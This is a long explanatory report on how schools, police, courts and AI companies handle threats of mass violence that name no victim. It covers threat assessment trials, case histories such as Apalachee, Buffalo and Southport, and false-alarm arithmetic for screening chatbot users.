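The one randomized trial measured how schools treated students after a threat (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012, *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*). In a district with about 32,000 students, researchers randomly chose 20 of the 40 schools for immediate training, while the other 20 waited a year. During that year staff identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the others.

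| What happened to the student | Trained schools | Untrained schools |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 56% | 25% |
| Parent conference | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Move to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

The training clearly changed what the adults did. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few for the researchers to tell whether the training also affected violence.

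The trial found no significant difference between the effects on Black and white students, but with only 48 white students, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Later studies of suspension are weaker, because schools chose whether to adopt the method. Cornell and Lovegrove compared 971 Virginia schools that had adopted it with 824 that had not, and found 19 percent fewer long-term suspensions in the first group. Daviess cites a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools in which more use of threat assessment did not lower suspension rates. In the large statewide studies she cites, schools still suspended 43 percent of assessed students in Virginia and 26 percent in Florida, although the great majority stayed at the same school.

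Cornell and colleagues report that among students assessed in Virginia, Florida and Colorado, racial differences in discipline were small or absent. The comparison includes only students who had already been referred, so it can't show whether referrals were fair. The toolkit acknowledges that some studies have found that schools refer students of color and students with disabilities at higher rates. *Referral rates for school threat assessment* (Cornell, Kerere and colleagues, 2025) describes the disproportionately high rate among students with disabilities as a particular concern.

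Cornell and colleagues argue in the toolkit that a high referral rate does no harm if it brings students help instead of punishment. Maeng, Cowley and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?*, which reports that about three-quarters of 23,134 assessed students in Florida received support of some kind. If schools had referred Black students on weaker grounds, one would expect a smaller share of those students to attack anyone afterwards. Kerere and Cornell's Florida figures show slightly more attacks by Black students, with odds 26 percent higher. But the staff who refer students also decide which fights to record, so this test is inconclusive.

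### What happens before the team hears

A team can assess only the threats that somebody reports. In a survey of 3,756 high school students that Cornell and Lovegrove cite, 12 percent had received a threat at school in the previous 30 days, and school authorities had heard about only 26 percent of the threats.

*Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* (Fiedler, Sommer and colleagues, 2020) examined police and court files on German attacks between 2002 and 2013. Not every attacker used a gun, but all had meant to kill several people at a school. In all 11 cases, at least one other young person knew something about the plan or knew that the attacker was considering one. In nine cases a peer tried to talk the attacker out of it, but a peer told an adult in only five. In three cases peers thought it was a joke and told the attacker to go ahead.

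The friends had usually found an explanation, such as that one attacker always said such things when he was angry with a teacher, or that another spoke with "a touch of irony in her voice". Violent video games didn't stand out, because everyone played them. Teachers explained warning behaviors as laziness, rebellion or puberty. When one student suddenly signed up for tutoring a week before his attack, his teachers took it as a good sign. Fiedler and colleagues concluded that once people had an explanation, they generally stopped worrying and told nobody.

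School staff had talked to all 11 students and been in touch with all their parents. In eight cases a staff member told a colleague about a worry, but the school assessed the information in a structured way in only two. Schools involved the police in four cases, after the student had made a threat with concrete details, so a vaguer threat was less likely to reach them.

The study covers only students who went on to attack, so every innocent explanation looks foolish in hindsight. Such explanations are usually right, and teams rely on them when they resolve a transient threat. But a team also has to ask the student about the threat, talk to other witnesses, and keep a note. One German student never asked his classmate about her threats because her problems seemed minor to him.

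Tip lines are meant to make reporting easier. Cornell and colleagues list programs in 27 states and prefer confidential reports, in which staff know who is reporting but keep it secret, because staff can judge the source and ask more questions. Some students will report only if nobody knows who they are, so schools are advised to offer anonymous reporting as well, and some anonymous systems let staff write back. Over 70 percent of the concerns reported to Michigan's OK2SAY line were new to the school, according to slides from the Michigan Association of School Psychologists (MASP, 2023). That suggests the line reaches students who would otherwise stay silent, but the figure doesn't measure how many tips were accurate. Other tips go to the police or the FBI, as they did a year before the 2024 shooting at Apalachee High School in Georgia. Some schools also use software that scans students'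 messages.

Anonymous threats are harder to handle than anonymous tips. If someone writes "everyone dies Friday" on a bathroom wall, the team has nobody to interview and nobody who can explain or apologize. Under Cornell's definition, the threat is substantive by default because the writer's intention is unclear. The principal has to decide whether to search the building, bring in more officers or close for the day while the police try to trace the writer. Until the police find the writer, the school can protect only the building. If the threat did not identify a school, a school could not be confident that it was protecting the right building.

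### Exclusion and arrest

Some critics think the process itself does harm. The National Disability Rights Network's *The Problems with Threat Assessments in Schools* objects that a report stays in a child's records whatever the team decides, that staff intrude on the family's private life, and that parents may have to pay for evaluations or keep the child at home in the meantime. The complaint about records applies even to the first Owen, who was only angry about a test. His file is useful if he repeats the threat, but that is a reason to keep it for a year or two, with strict limits on who sees it, rather than for the rest of his schooling.

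Expulsion and arrest are the more serious worry. Tennessee's legislators required schools to expel students for threats of mass violence and, less than two weeks later, required them to carry out threat assessments, according to Youth Today. Cornell called the two approaches "antithetical". The expulsion rule affects threats that name no one the most, because a student who threatens one classmate has not threatened mass violence. A Tennessee school later agreed to pay $100,000 to the family of an 11-year-old whom police had arrested under a school threats law, according to a ProPublica report listed in End Zero Tolerance's *Other Safety Measures*.

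Arrests after an assessment are rare. Daviess cites two large studies in which police took action in 1 and 1.8 percent of cases. In Virginia schools using Cornell's method, 5 percent of threats led to criminal charges and 1 percent to arrest, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. But Florida schools carried out more than 23,000 assessments in a year, so even a 1 percent arrest rate there would mean about 230 children arrested.

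Cornell's main reply to critics is that many schools misuse the term "threat assessment." In EdSurge's *Schools Are Desperate to Stop Violence. Will These New Guidelines Help?* (2024), he says that the practices schools call by that name vary and are not always based on evidence. The trial partly supports him, since trained staff suspended fewer students. But that doesn't help a child whose school has a team in name only, and there must be many such schools now that nearly all have teams. A Learning Policy Institute report, summarized in Alliance for Quality Education's *Keeping Schools Safe?*, similarly links threat assessment to fewer suspensions where schools have strong mental health support, and to punitive use where they lack staff and training.

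School psychologists seem to agree with both sides. Robinson, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *School Safety Concerns and Solutions*, analyzed written answers from 538 school psychologists, whose main proposed solutions included threat assessment and whose main worries included short staffing. The shortage matters especially when a threat names no target, because keeping the student in school depends mostly on staff time. Someone has to check Owen's bag every morning, see him every week and notice if he stops coming.

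## What police can do when no victim or place is named

Schools, relatives, therapists and AI companies can all report a threat to the police. Officers can arrest someone, search a home or ask a judge to take someone's guns, but only if they meet the legal conditions for each. If they can't meet any of these conditions, they can do little more than go to the person's home and ask questions.

### The tips about a school in Georgia

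In May 2023 the FBI's National Threat Operations Center received several anonymous tips about online threats to carry out a school shooting. The posts included pictures of guns but, according to the FBI, gave no location or time. Within 24 hours agents had traced them to Georgia, and the FBI's Atlanta office alerted the sheriff of Jackson County. As Keener reports in *FBI says suspect in Apalachee High School shooting connected to 2023 school*, the sheriff's office interviewed 13-year-old Colt Gray and his father, Colin. The boy denied making the threats. His father said there were hunting guns in the house but that his son could not use them unsupervised. The investigators concluded that they lacked probable cause for an arrest, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that the boy had committed a crime.

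On September 4, 2024, Gray killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School, in neighboring Barrow County. His father had bought him the rifle as a Christmas present seven months after the interview. In July 2026 Gray pleaded guilty to 55 counts, including murder, and a judge sentenced him to life without parole, according to WPLG's *Teen gets life without parole for killing 4* (2026).

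When police can trace the writer of a threat that names no target, they can often narrow down the place as well. Campus Safety Magazine's *Apalachee School Shooting Suspect’s Previous District Was Not Notified of 2023 Investigation* (2024) describes the 2023 threat as one against a middle school, which is more specific than the FBI's account. Under either account, once the officers had a 13-year-old suspect, the most likely target was the school he attended.

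Accounts differ on whether anyone warned that school. A captain in the sheriff's office wrote to the FBI, "we have made area schools aware and will monitor this subject", and the FBI repeated this after the shooting. Two days after the attack, Sheriff Janis Mangum said the Jefferson City district, where Gray had been a student, had no record of any warning. When a reporter asked whether her office had dropped the ball, she said it had not in the investigation but "probably" had in notifying the district. Her only evidence of a warning was the captain's note, and she had not yet spoken to him.

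The captain may have made a phone call that nobody wrote down. But an unrecorded call would have been of little use, because Gray had recently moved to the Barrow County schools by the time of the attack. His new school could have learned what his old school should have known only from a written file that followed him. Telling a school was also the one step in this case that required no probable cause, and it could have led to the kind of assessment described in the previous section, including a conversation with the father about guns. Nobody can say whether that would have stopped him. On the morning of the shooting, his mother phoned the school to report an "extreme emergency". An administrator went to the right classroom but, according to a classmate, looked for another student with a similar name.

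### Whether a threat must have a victim to be a crime

The Georgia investigators had a crime to investigate. Georgia's offense of making a terroristic threat covers a threat of violence made to terrorize others, or in reckless disregard of the risk of doing so, even if the speaker names no one. But the investigators could not show that the boy had written the posts.

Federal law is similar. In 2015 Mohammad Khan, an Uber driver in the Chicago area who carried a loaded gun in his car, wrote on Facebook that he was going to kill people. He described them only by type, such as wealthy people, students and people walking their dogs. A jury convicted him under 18 U.S.C. 875(c), which makes it a crime to send a threat "to injure the person of another" across state lines. Khan argued on appeal that he had not threatened any particular person, but in *United States v. Khan* (2019) the Court of Appeals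 for the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction, holding that the statute does not require a specific victim.

Khan's argument had some support in the Supreme Court's language. The First Amendment does not protect "true threats", which the court described in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as serious expressions of an intent to commit violence against "a particular individual or group of individuals". A defense lawyer could argue that "people walking their dogs" is not a particular group. But *Black* was about cross burning, and the justices were not deciding how specific a target must be. Justice Kagan's majority opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) defined true threats without the words about a particular individual or group.

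*Counterman* did make threats harder to prosecute in another way. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer, and Colorado convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he knew there was a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway.

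A vague speaker can often say he did not know this. Khan would have had trouble saying so, because he repeated himself in public posts for weeks. Mark, the invented warehouse worker who told his sister that many people would "find out what this feels like", could say he meant that they would lose their jobs too. His words aren't clearly a threat of violence, so the detective could not arrest him for them. Vagueness about the act makes a threat much harder to prosecute than vagueness about the victim does.

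### The Buffalo gunman's general threat

In June 2021 Payton Gendron, a 17-year-old at a high school in Conklin, New York, answered a class question about his future plans with "murder-suicide". He mentioned no victim or place. State troopers took him to a hospital under a law that lets officers detain people who appear to be mentally ill and likely to cause serious harm to themselves or others, whether or not they have named a victim. Such detention lasts only as long as doctors think the person needs to be there. Gendron said he had been joking, and the hospital released him after about a day.

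He later bought a semi-automatic rifle legally, since a psychiatric evaluation does not by itself bar anyone from buying a gun. On May 14, 2022, he killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. He had written in an online diary that the answer was not a joke. According to the diary, he chose the supermarket only in early 2022, so police could not have learned which place to protect by interviewing him in June 2021.

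Since 2019, New York had allowed police to ask a judge for an extreme risk protection order, a civil order that temporarily bars someone from having guns. The state police did not seek one for Gendron, and officials later described his remark as a general threat. Within weeks of the shooting, the state required police and district attorneys to apply for an order whenever they have credible information that someone is likely to cause serious harm, and applications rose steeply.

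It also created the offense of making a threat of mass harm. A person commits it by threatening to kill or seriously injure people at a school, place of worship, business, government building or other place of assembly, with intent to intimidate a group or create public alarm. The speaker need not name the victims, and can be convicted even if he never meant to carry out the threat or made it to someone who was not in danger. The basic offense is only a class B misdemeanor, but it gives officers grounds to arrest the speaker and to seek a warrant to search his home or phone.

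The new offense fits someone who posts that he will shoot up a school much better than it fits Gendron, who wrote two words on a class assignment. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove that Gendron wanted to alarm anybody. People who reveal a real intention to a friend, a doctor or a chatbot usually aren't trying to frighten the public, so the change to the gun law is likely to matter more for them.

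### Extreme risk protection orders

More than twenty American states have extreme risk laws, which vary in their details. In New York, a police officer, relative or school official can apply to a judge for an order against someone. The judge can issue a temporary order the same day, without hearing the other side, if there is probable cause to think the person is likely to cause serious harm. The police then collect any guns, and the order bars the person from buying more. Within days the judge holds a hearing where the person can respond. The order can continue for up to a year if the applicant proves the danger by clear and convincing evidence.

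At each step the judge has to decide how dangerous this person is with a gun, which doesn't require knowing whom he might shoot. An application about Mark could cite the rifle he bought in May, the stranger he punched and the dog he gave away. The order would also protect people he hasn't yet thought of harming. A criminal charge, by contrast, depends on what he said and whether he understood how it sounded.

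In *Extreme risk protection orders in response to threats of multiple victim/mass shooting in six U.S. states*, Zeoli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 6,787 applications for these orders from California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Maryland and Washington. In 662 of them, about one in ten, the person had threatened to kill at least three people. Schools were the most common target, followed by businesses, then partners and their families. Judges granted the great majority of these applications.

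The study shows that police and judges already use the orders against threats of mass violence. It doesn't show how many shootings they prevented, because the researchers had no comparison group of similar people who kept their guns. The researchers also relied on applications written by people who wanted an order. An earlier study by Wintemute and colleagues (2019) found 21 California cases in which someone sought an order for fear of a mass shooting, and none of the threatened shootings took place. That is encouraging, but most people who threaten a shooting never carry one out, so there would probably have been none in these cases anyway.

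An order also does nothing about knives or cars, and an innocent person can lose the use of a gun for days before any hearing, although that is a much smaller loss than a night in jail. Georgia had no such law in 2023, and an order might have failed there even if it had. Officers would have had to persuade a judge that a boy who denied the posts had written them, and the guns belonged to his father. An order against the boy would at least have made it harder for his father to give him a rifle at Christmas.

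In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment allows a federal law that disarms people under certain domestic violence orders. It reasoned that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety. Zackey Rahimi had threatened a known woman, and the opinion does not settle whether the same reasoning covers a threat to people in general. Lower courts will have to decide that. The reasoning should apply, since someone who may shoot strangers is at least as dangerous as someone who may shoot a former partner.

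### Southport, where police had grounds to act

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured eight other children and two adults. Police had known about him for almost five years. Britain's main scheme to stop people becoming terrorists is called Prevent. Teachers refer a worrying student, counter-terrorism police assess the case, and if they see a risk they send it to a Channel panel, where the police, the council and health services arrange help.

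Schools referred the boy to Prevent three times, and police closed the case each time without sending it to a panel. The Home Office's *Prevent learning review* (2025) gives the history:

| Referral | What the school reported | Police decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Exclusion from his last school for carrying a knife; searches for school shootings | Closed January 2020: very vulnerable, but no terrorism concern |
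| February 2021 | Social media posts that suggested radicalization | Closed after 16 days: posts not relevant to terrorism |
| April 2021 | A search for "London Bomb"; interest in the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | Closed after 14 days: other services were meeting his needs |

The officers looked for an ideology and found none. But officials had told Prevent staff in a June 2019 letter that the scheme could cover people obsessed with mass violence "without specifically targeting a particular group", and had given school shootings as an example. The review concluded that he should have been referred to Channel.

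Six days after the first referral, he went to his former school with a knife and a hockey stick, intending to kill a student he believed had bullied him. He couldn't reach that student and attacked another at random, so warning the intended victim would not have protected the student he attacked.

The clearest chance to stop him came on March 17, 2022, when he went missing from home and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone, but did not say whom. The officers did not need a named target to arrest him, because carrying a knife in public without a good reason is a crime in England. Instead, they put the incident down to his mental health and did not arrest him. The Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, found that officers with an adequate understanding of his history would have arrested him and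 probably searched his home. There they would have found seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin. *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* (Jacques, 2026) reports that Lancashire's police force accepts that it could have arrested him.

Fulford's most important conclusion was that no agency took responsibility for the danger the boy posed to others. The existing systems were designed for other people: Prevent for potential terrorists, child protection for children at risk of harm, and the arrangements for supervising dangerous offenders mainly for people convicted of serious crimes. The police thought their work was done once they had referred him elsewhere. When he changed schools in March 2022, his old school sent his file, but the new one did not open it until after the murders, which makes the Georgia dispute over who told whom look less unusual. Fulford also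 blamed the parents, who knew in the final week that their son had weapons and wanted to attack someone. He concluded that the attack would not have happened if they had told the authorities.

The government accepted the findings. According to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), a senior officer must now approve the closure of any repeat referral, and new guidance makes clear that a referral does not require an identifiable ideology. These changes address the errors of 2021, but they also send more people to a scheme built to deal with terrorism. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found that Prevent helped the people who received its support. It also found that referrals were rising, with a growing share lacking a clear ideology, and that this was straining Prevent and raising the risk of inconsistent decisions.

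When schools and colleges referred children to Prevent, at least 65 percent of the referrals ended with the child returned to the care of the school or college, according to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026). An education official told the inquiry in October 2026 that the system was not working for schools (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*). Councils asked for guidance on violent people so that they would not have to decide whether each one was a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). The inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider which agency should be in charge.

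Britain is also closing a gap in its criminal law. *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (Hall, 2025), by the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended a new offense of planning a mass killing without a terrorist motive. Hall pointed out that under existing law, police who raided a house and found a careful handwritten plan for a massacre could not prosecute its author if he had shown it to nobody, according to BBC News' *New law needed for Southport-type attacks, says terror watchdog*. The proposed offense would cover anyone who intends to kill two or more people and does anything to prepare for it. In July 2026 the government said it was introducing legislation.

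This offense suits a threat with no named target better than a threat crime does, because it is based on preparation, which research on attackers suggests is better evidence than words. The police would not need to know the target. Prosecutors would still have to prove that whoever wrote a plan meant to carry it out, and some people write violent fantasies they do not intend to act on. The offense alone would not have helped in Southport, because the police did not know what the boy had been buying.

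### What police owe to people nobody can name

Police officers who have the power to act do not necessarily have a duty to use it. In American law the police generally owe protection to the public as a whole, so individuals cannot sue them for failing to provide it. The best-known statement of the rule is *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981). Women in a Washington house had called the police twice about intruders, but officers left without going in, and the intruders held and assaulted the women for hours. The court rejected the women's suit. The rule has exceptions, such as when an officer promises someone protection and that person relies on it.

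In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), a woman repeatedly asked the police to enforce a court order against her husband after he took their three daughters. He killed the girls, and the court held that she had no constitutional right to enforcement. A stranger shot by someone who had threatened "people" would have an even weaker claim, because no court order protected the stranger and the threat named no one.

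Governments have sometimes paid settlements over missed warnings. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI she feared that Nikolas Cruz would shoot up a school, but she did not say which one. FBI staff never passed the tip to the Miami office. Five weeks later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The families sued the federal government, which agreed in 2022 to pay $127.5 million without admitting fault. A settlement creates no legal duty, but this one gave the FBI a strong reason to move quickly on vague tips like those from Georgia.

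Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, imposes a duty to protect life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a student had shot the boy and killed his father after months of warning signs. The European Court of Human Rights held that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an "identified individual or individuals". It found that the British police had not breached this duty. The test resembles the American rule for therapists in requiring both an identifiable victim and an imminent threat.

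Four years later, in *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the court recognized a second duty, to give society at large some protection from violent prisoners the state lets out. Prisoners on leave or on a work-release scheme had killed a passer-by in Milan while escaping from a bank robbery, and nobody could have identified him beforehand as a victim. The court found that Italy had met the duty because its system for granting leave was careful enough. Under this duty, James F.'s victim would have had a better argument than he had in California.

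The court later extended the second duty beyond prisoners. In *Bljakaj and Others v. Croatia* (2014), police dealt with a disturbed man and left him unsupervised, and later that day he killed his wife's lawyer. The court held Croatia responsible although the lawyer had not been an obvious target.

*Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) is the closest case to a threat with no named target. In September 2008 Finnish police saw online videos of a student firing a pistol, and an officer interviewed him. The officer decided not to take the gun, which the student owned legally. The next day he killed ten people at his college in Kauhajoki. The court agreed that the police had no reason to foresee an immediate attack on identified people, so they had not breached the *Osman* duty. It still found that Finland had violated the right to life, because taking the gun while they investigated would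 have been a reasonable precaution that interfered little with the student's rights. The judges stressed the special danger of firearms, so the ruling may not extend to other weapons, such as kitchen knives.

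## False alarms and the point at which acting is justified

In the Finnish case, the judges weighed a danger the police could not measure against a small intrusion on a student who legally owned a pistol. Anyone deciding whether to act on a vague threat makes a similar comparison. The answer depends partly on how many of the people who cause concern would ever have hurt anybody.

### The arithmetic quoted in *Thompson*

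Justice Richardson's opinion for the Supreme Court of California in *Thompson* quotes a law student's calculation, from a 1975 law review comment, about an imaginary test for future killers. The calculation assumes that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that the test correctly classifies 95 percent of future killers and 95 percent of everyone else. If officials test 100,000 people, 100 of them will kill, and the test identifies 95 of those. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,900 others, which is 4,995 people. So fewer than 2 percent of the 5,090 people who test positive will kill.

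The student asked how a society that would let ten guilty men go free to spare one innocent could lock up "fifty-four harmless people" to stop one killer. The student got 54 instead of 53 by dividing all 5,090 people by 95, rather than only the harmless ones, but the error doesn't undermine the argument.

The result is surprising because 95 percent sounds close to certainty. But that figure is the chance that a killer will test positive. An assessor needs to know the chance that someone who tests positive is a killer, and this depends on the base rate, meaning how common killers are among the people tested. The general formula is:

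share of alarms that are true = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of attackers the test flags, and f is the share of harmless people it flags. In the student's example, b is 0.001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05, so 1.9 percent of the people flagged are attackers.

An alarm multiplies the odds by s/f. In the example, s/f is 19, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 19:999. For half the alarms to be true, the test could flag only about one in 1,000 harmless people.

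### Screening a billion users

An AI company that screens all its users faces a much lower base rate than the student assumed. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million of them will carry out a serious attack in the coming year. An automated check flags 95 percent of the future attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else, a fiftieth of the false alarm rate of the student's test. A second check of everyone flagged keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. These numbers are all illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

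| Stage | Future attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| After the first check | 1,140 | about 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| After the second check | 1,026 | about 12,000 | 8% |

The second check makes the list usable, but the two checks together miss 174 future attackers, and 12 of every 13 people left on the list are harmless.

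The 8 percent also depends on how common attackers are. If only one user in ten million were a future attacker, the same checks would leave 103 attackers among the same 12,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be true. The example also assumes that the company screens each person once. A company that screens every week will flag new harmless people each time, while the number of attackers stays the same.

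According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. So either its systems raise far fewer alarms than these, or its reviewers discard nearly all of them.

### Two checks that make the same mistake

Multiplying the percentages in this way is valid only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, meaning that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless user whom the first check flagged than any other harmless user. That is often untrue. If a novelist uses a chatbot to write chapters narrated by a gunman, the first check may flag her because the chapters describe a massacre, and a second program that reads the same chapters may flag her for the same reason.

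Suppose such cases cause the second check to clear only 80 percent of the false alarms instead of 99 percent. Then 240,000 harmless users stay on the list, and the share of true alarms drops from 8 percent to about 0.4 percent. Dependence between the two checks can help a little with real attackers, since those the first check caught are probably the most blatant. But even if the second check kept all 1,140 of them, the list would gain only 114 true alarms, along with 228,000 more false ones.

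OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes two such checks: automated detection, then an assessment of whatever it flags. A human reviewer is better than a keyword list at recognizing that a passage comes from a novel. But a reviewer who reads only the flagged conversation can't tell whether the user owns a rifle or has just lost a job.

A second check helps most when it adds new information, as when a school team interviews the student and asks the parents about guns. A chatbot can do a little of this by asking the user. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes a school chatbot that responds to signs of danger by telling the student it is concerned and asking whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, the program asks what is happening and alerts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads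 the chat within 24 hours. The student's answer is new evidence, and the clinician's review gives some protection against a student who lies. The study measured changes in students' distress, so it doesn't show how often the alarms were right.

### What monitoring software flags in schools

The software that American schools use to read what students write is the nearest thing to a field test of mass screening. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes its use on millions of students. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Ten said they used AI to flag students, but only six said people reviewed the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and two said their staff might contact the police at their own discretion.

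The best-documented results come from Lawrence, Kansas, where reporters obtained the school district's data through a public records request. In November 2023 the district began using Gaggle, software that monitors students' computer use. Within weeks the alerts had overwhelmed staff and the superintendent had apologized, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in one ten-month period. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials also said it had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

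If a third of the alerts were worth someone's attention, Gaggle did far better than the imaginary chatbot. But it was looking for much more common problems, such as depression, drug use and self-harm, which raises the share of alarms that are true. The officials also counted suicide and violence together, and they were judging whether an alert deserved a response, which is easier than judging whether a student would have hurt someone. An essay in Time pointed out that no study had checked how many of the students such programs flagged as suicidal were really at risk, or how many at-risk students the programs missed.

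In 2025 the Lawrence school district replaced Gaggle with a product from ManagedMethods, saving about $35,000 a year. Gaggle employs people to help evaluate what its software finds, whereas the new product appears to use only AI, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025). If so, the district has given up outside human review, and its own staff must now sort all the alerts.

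### How likely an attack has to be

Whether 8 percent is high enough depends on what the company would do next. A simple rule is to act when

p × e × H > C

where p is the probability that the person will attack, e is the share of the harm that the action would prevent, H is the harm the attack would do, and C is the cost of the action. That cost includes what it does to people who would never have hurt anyone, because they bear it whenever the alarm is false. Dividing both sides by e × H gives the lowest probability that justifies the action, C / (e × H).

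The law professor Fredrick Vars has applied similar reasoning to detention. In an abstract posted by Blackman (2012), he asks whether a 1 percent chance of a future crime can justify holding a sex offender indefinitely. He uses decision theory, with assumptions that favor the government, to calculate the minimum probability of reoffending that would justify detention. He finds that only one of the 20 jurisdictions with such detention requires a probability close to that minimum.

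The next table applies the rule to four actions, again using invented values. An attack has a harm of 1,000,000 on a scale where one concerned reply from a chatbot has a harm of 1.

| Action | Share of harm prevented (e) | Cost (C) | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot asks what is wrong and suggests help | 0.02 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Phone call to a known victim | 0.3 | 100 | 1 in 3,000 |
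| Police visit to the speaker | 0.2 | 5,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Warning to a whole neighborhood | 0.01 | 10,000 | certainty |

If the speaker names nobody, the phone call is impossible, and the closest substitute is a warning to everyone who might be in danger. That warning prevents much less of the harm and is much more burdensome, so this part of Richardson's argument is sound. The chatbot's reply and the police visit keep nearly the same values as before because both are directed at the speaker. Officers are somewhat less effective if they can't also guard the intended victim, but they can still talk to the man and ask about his guns.

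The probability of an attack doesn't change much either. A careful assessor would lower p somewhat because the threat is vague, but most of the evidence comes from the speaker's conduct.

On these values, someone flagged only by the first check has about a 1 in 1,050 chance of being a future attacker. That is enough to justify a concerned reply but far too low to justify a police visit. Someone flagged by both checks has about a 1 in 13 chance, which would justify the visit. If the base rate were one in ten million, that chance would be about 1 in 120, which would not. Whether the company should send officers to 13,000 homes therefore depends on the base rate, which nobody knows.

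Better estimates exist for people who have been reported. In the Florida schools study, about one threat assessment in 370 was followed by a serious injury. That rate is too low to justify a police visit using the table's values, which put the threshold at 1 in 40. The threshold would be even higher for a typical school assault, which does less harm than the attack in the table. But the schools had already taken precautions, so the risk without them was presumably higher.

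The rule also makes Justice Tobriner's objection to the student's calculation more precise. A 1.9 percent chance that someone will kill is a very good reason to tell his mother what he has said, though a poor reason to imprison him.

Some useful steps don't fit the formula directly. Reading the rest of a conversation prevents no harm by itself, so its e is zero, but it can shift p enough to change the next decision. It is worth doing if such a change is likely and the intrusion on the user's privacy is small.

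A more serious difficulty is that a large enough H justifies almost anything. If the feared attack were five times as deadly, the probability needed to justify a police visit would fall from 1 in 40 to 1 in 200, and an analyst who imagines a sufficiently terrible massacre can justify visiting nearly everyone. Counting all the downsides of the visits, including the effect on people who hear about them, solves part of the problem. Legal limits such as probable cause are also needed to protect people whose interests the calculation would always outweigh.

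### What mistaken intervention costs

A mistaken arrest can do serious harm, especially to a child. In August 2023 Gaggle flagged a message from a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school. Her friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, and when one asked about her plans, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The message named a group of people but no specific victim or place. According to Lurye, police arrested the girl that morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff could not first ask her friends what she had meant. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment".

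Reports from technology companies have also led to arrests. Lurye describes a Florida teenager who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. In September 2026, a Florida woman who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a diary wrote that she would attack the sheriff's office, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Anthropic reported her, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). Although her threat named a place, her case shows how serious the consequences of a referral can be for the people reported, whether or not they meant what they wrote.

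A welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether he is safe, is usually much milder, but it occasionally ends in a shooting. Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025), in *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, identified 2,454 people whom American police shot between 2015 and 2020 in encounters involving mental health symptoms or substance use. Two-thirds of them died. Officers had gone to 91 of these encounters to check on someone's wellbeing and to 74 because of a threat. A clinician or other non-police responder was present in 1 percent of the shootings.

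Calculating the risk per visit would require knowing how many visits the police made. The risk must be small, since about 15 such shootings a year began as wellbeing checks. Most of the people shot in the wider group were also threatening others at the time, so many of the 2,454 were in encounters that were already dangerous before any officer fired. But even a small risk adds up when a company refers thousands of harmless people, and officers who have been told that someone is talking about a massacre may arrive expecting a gunman.

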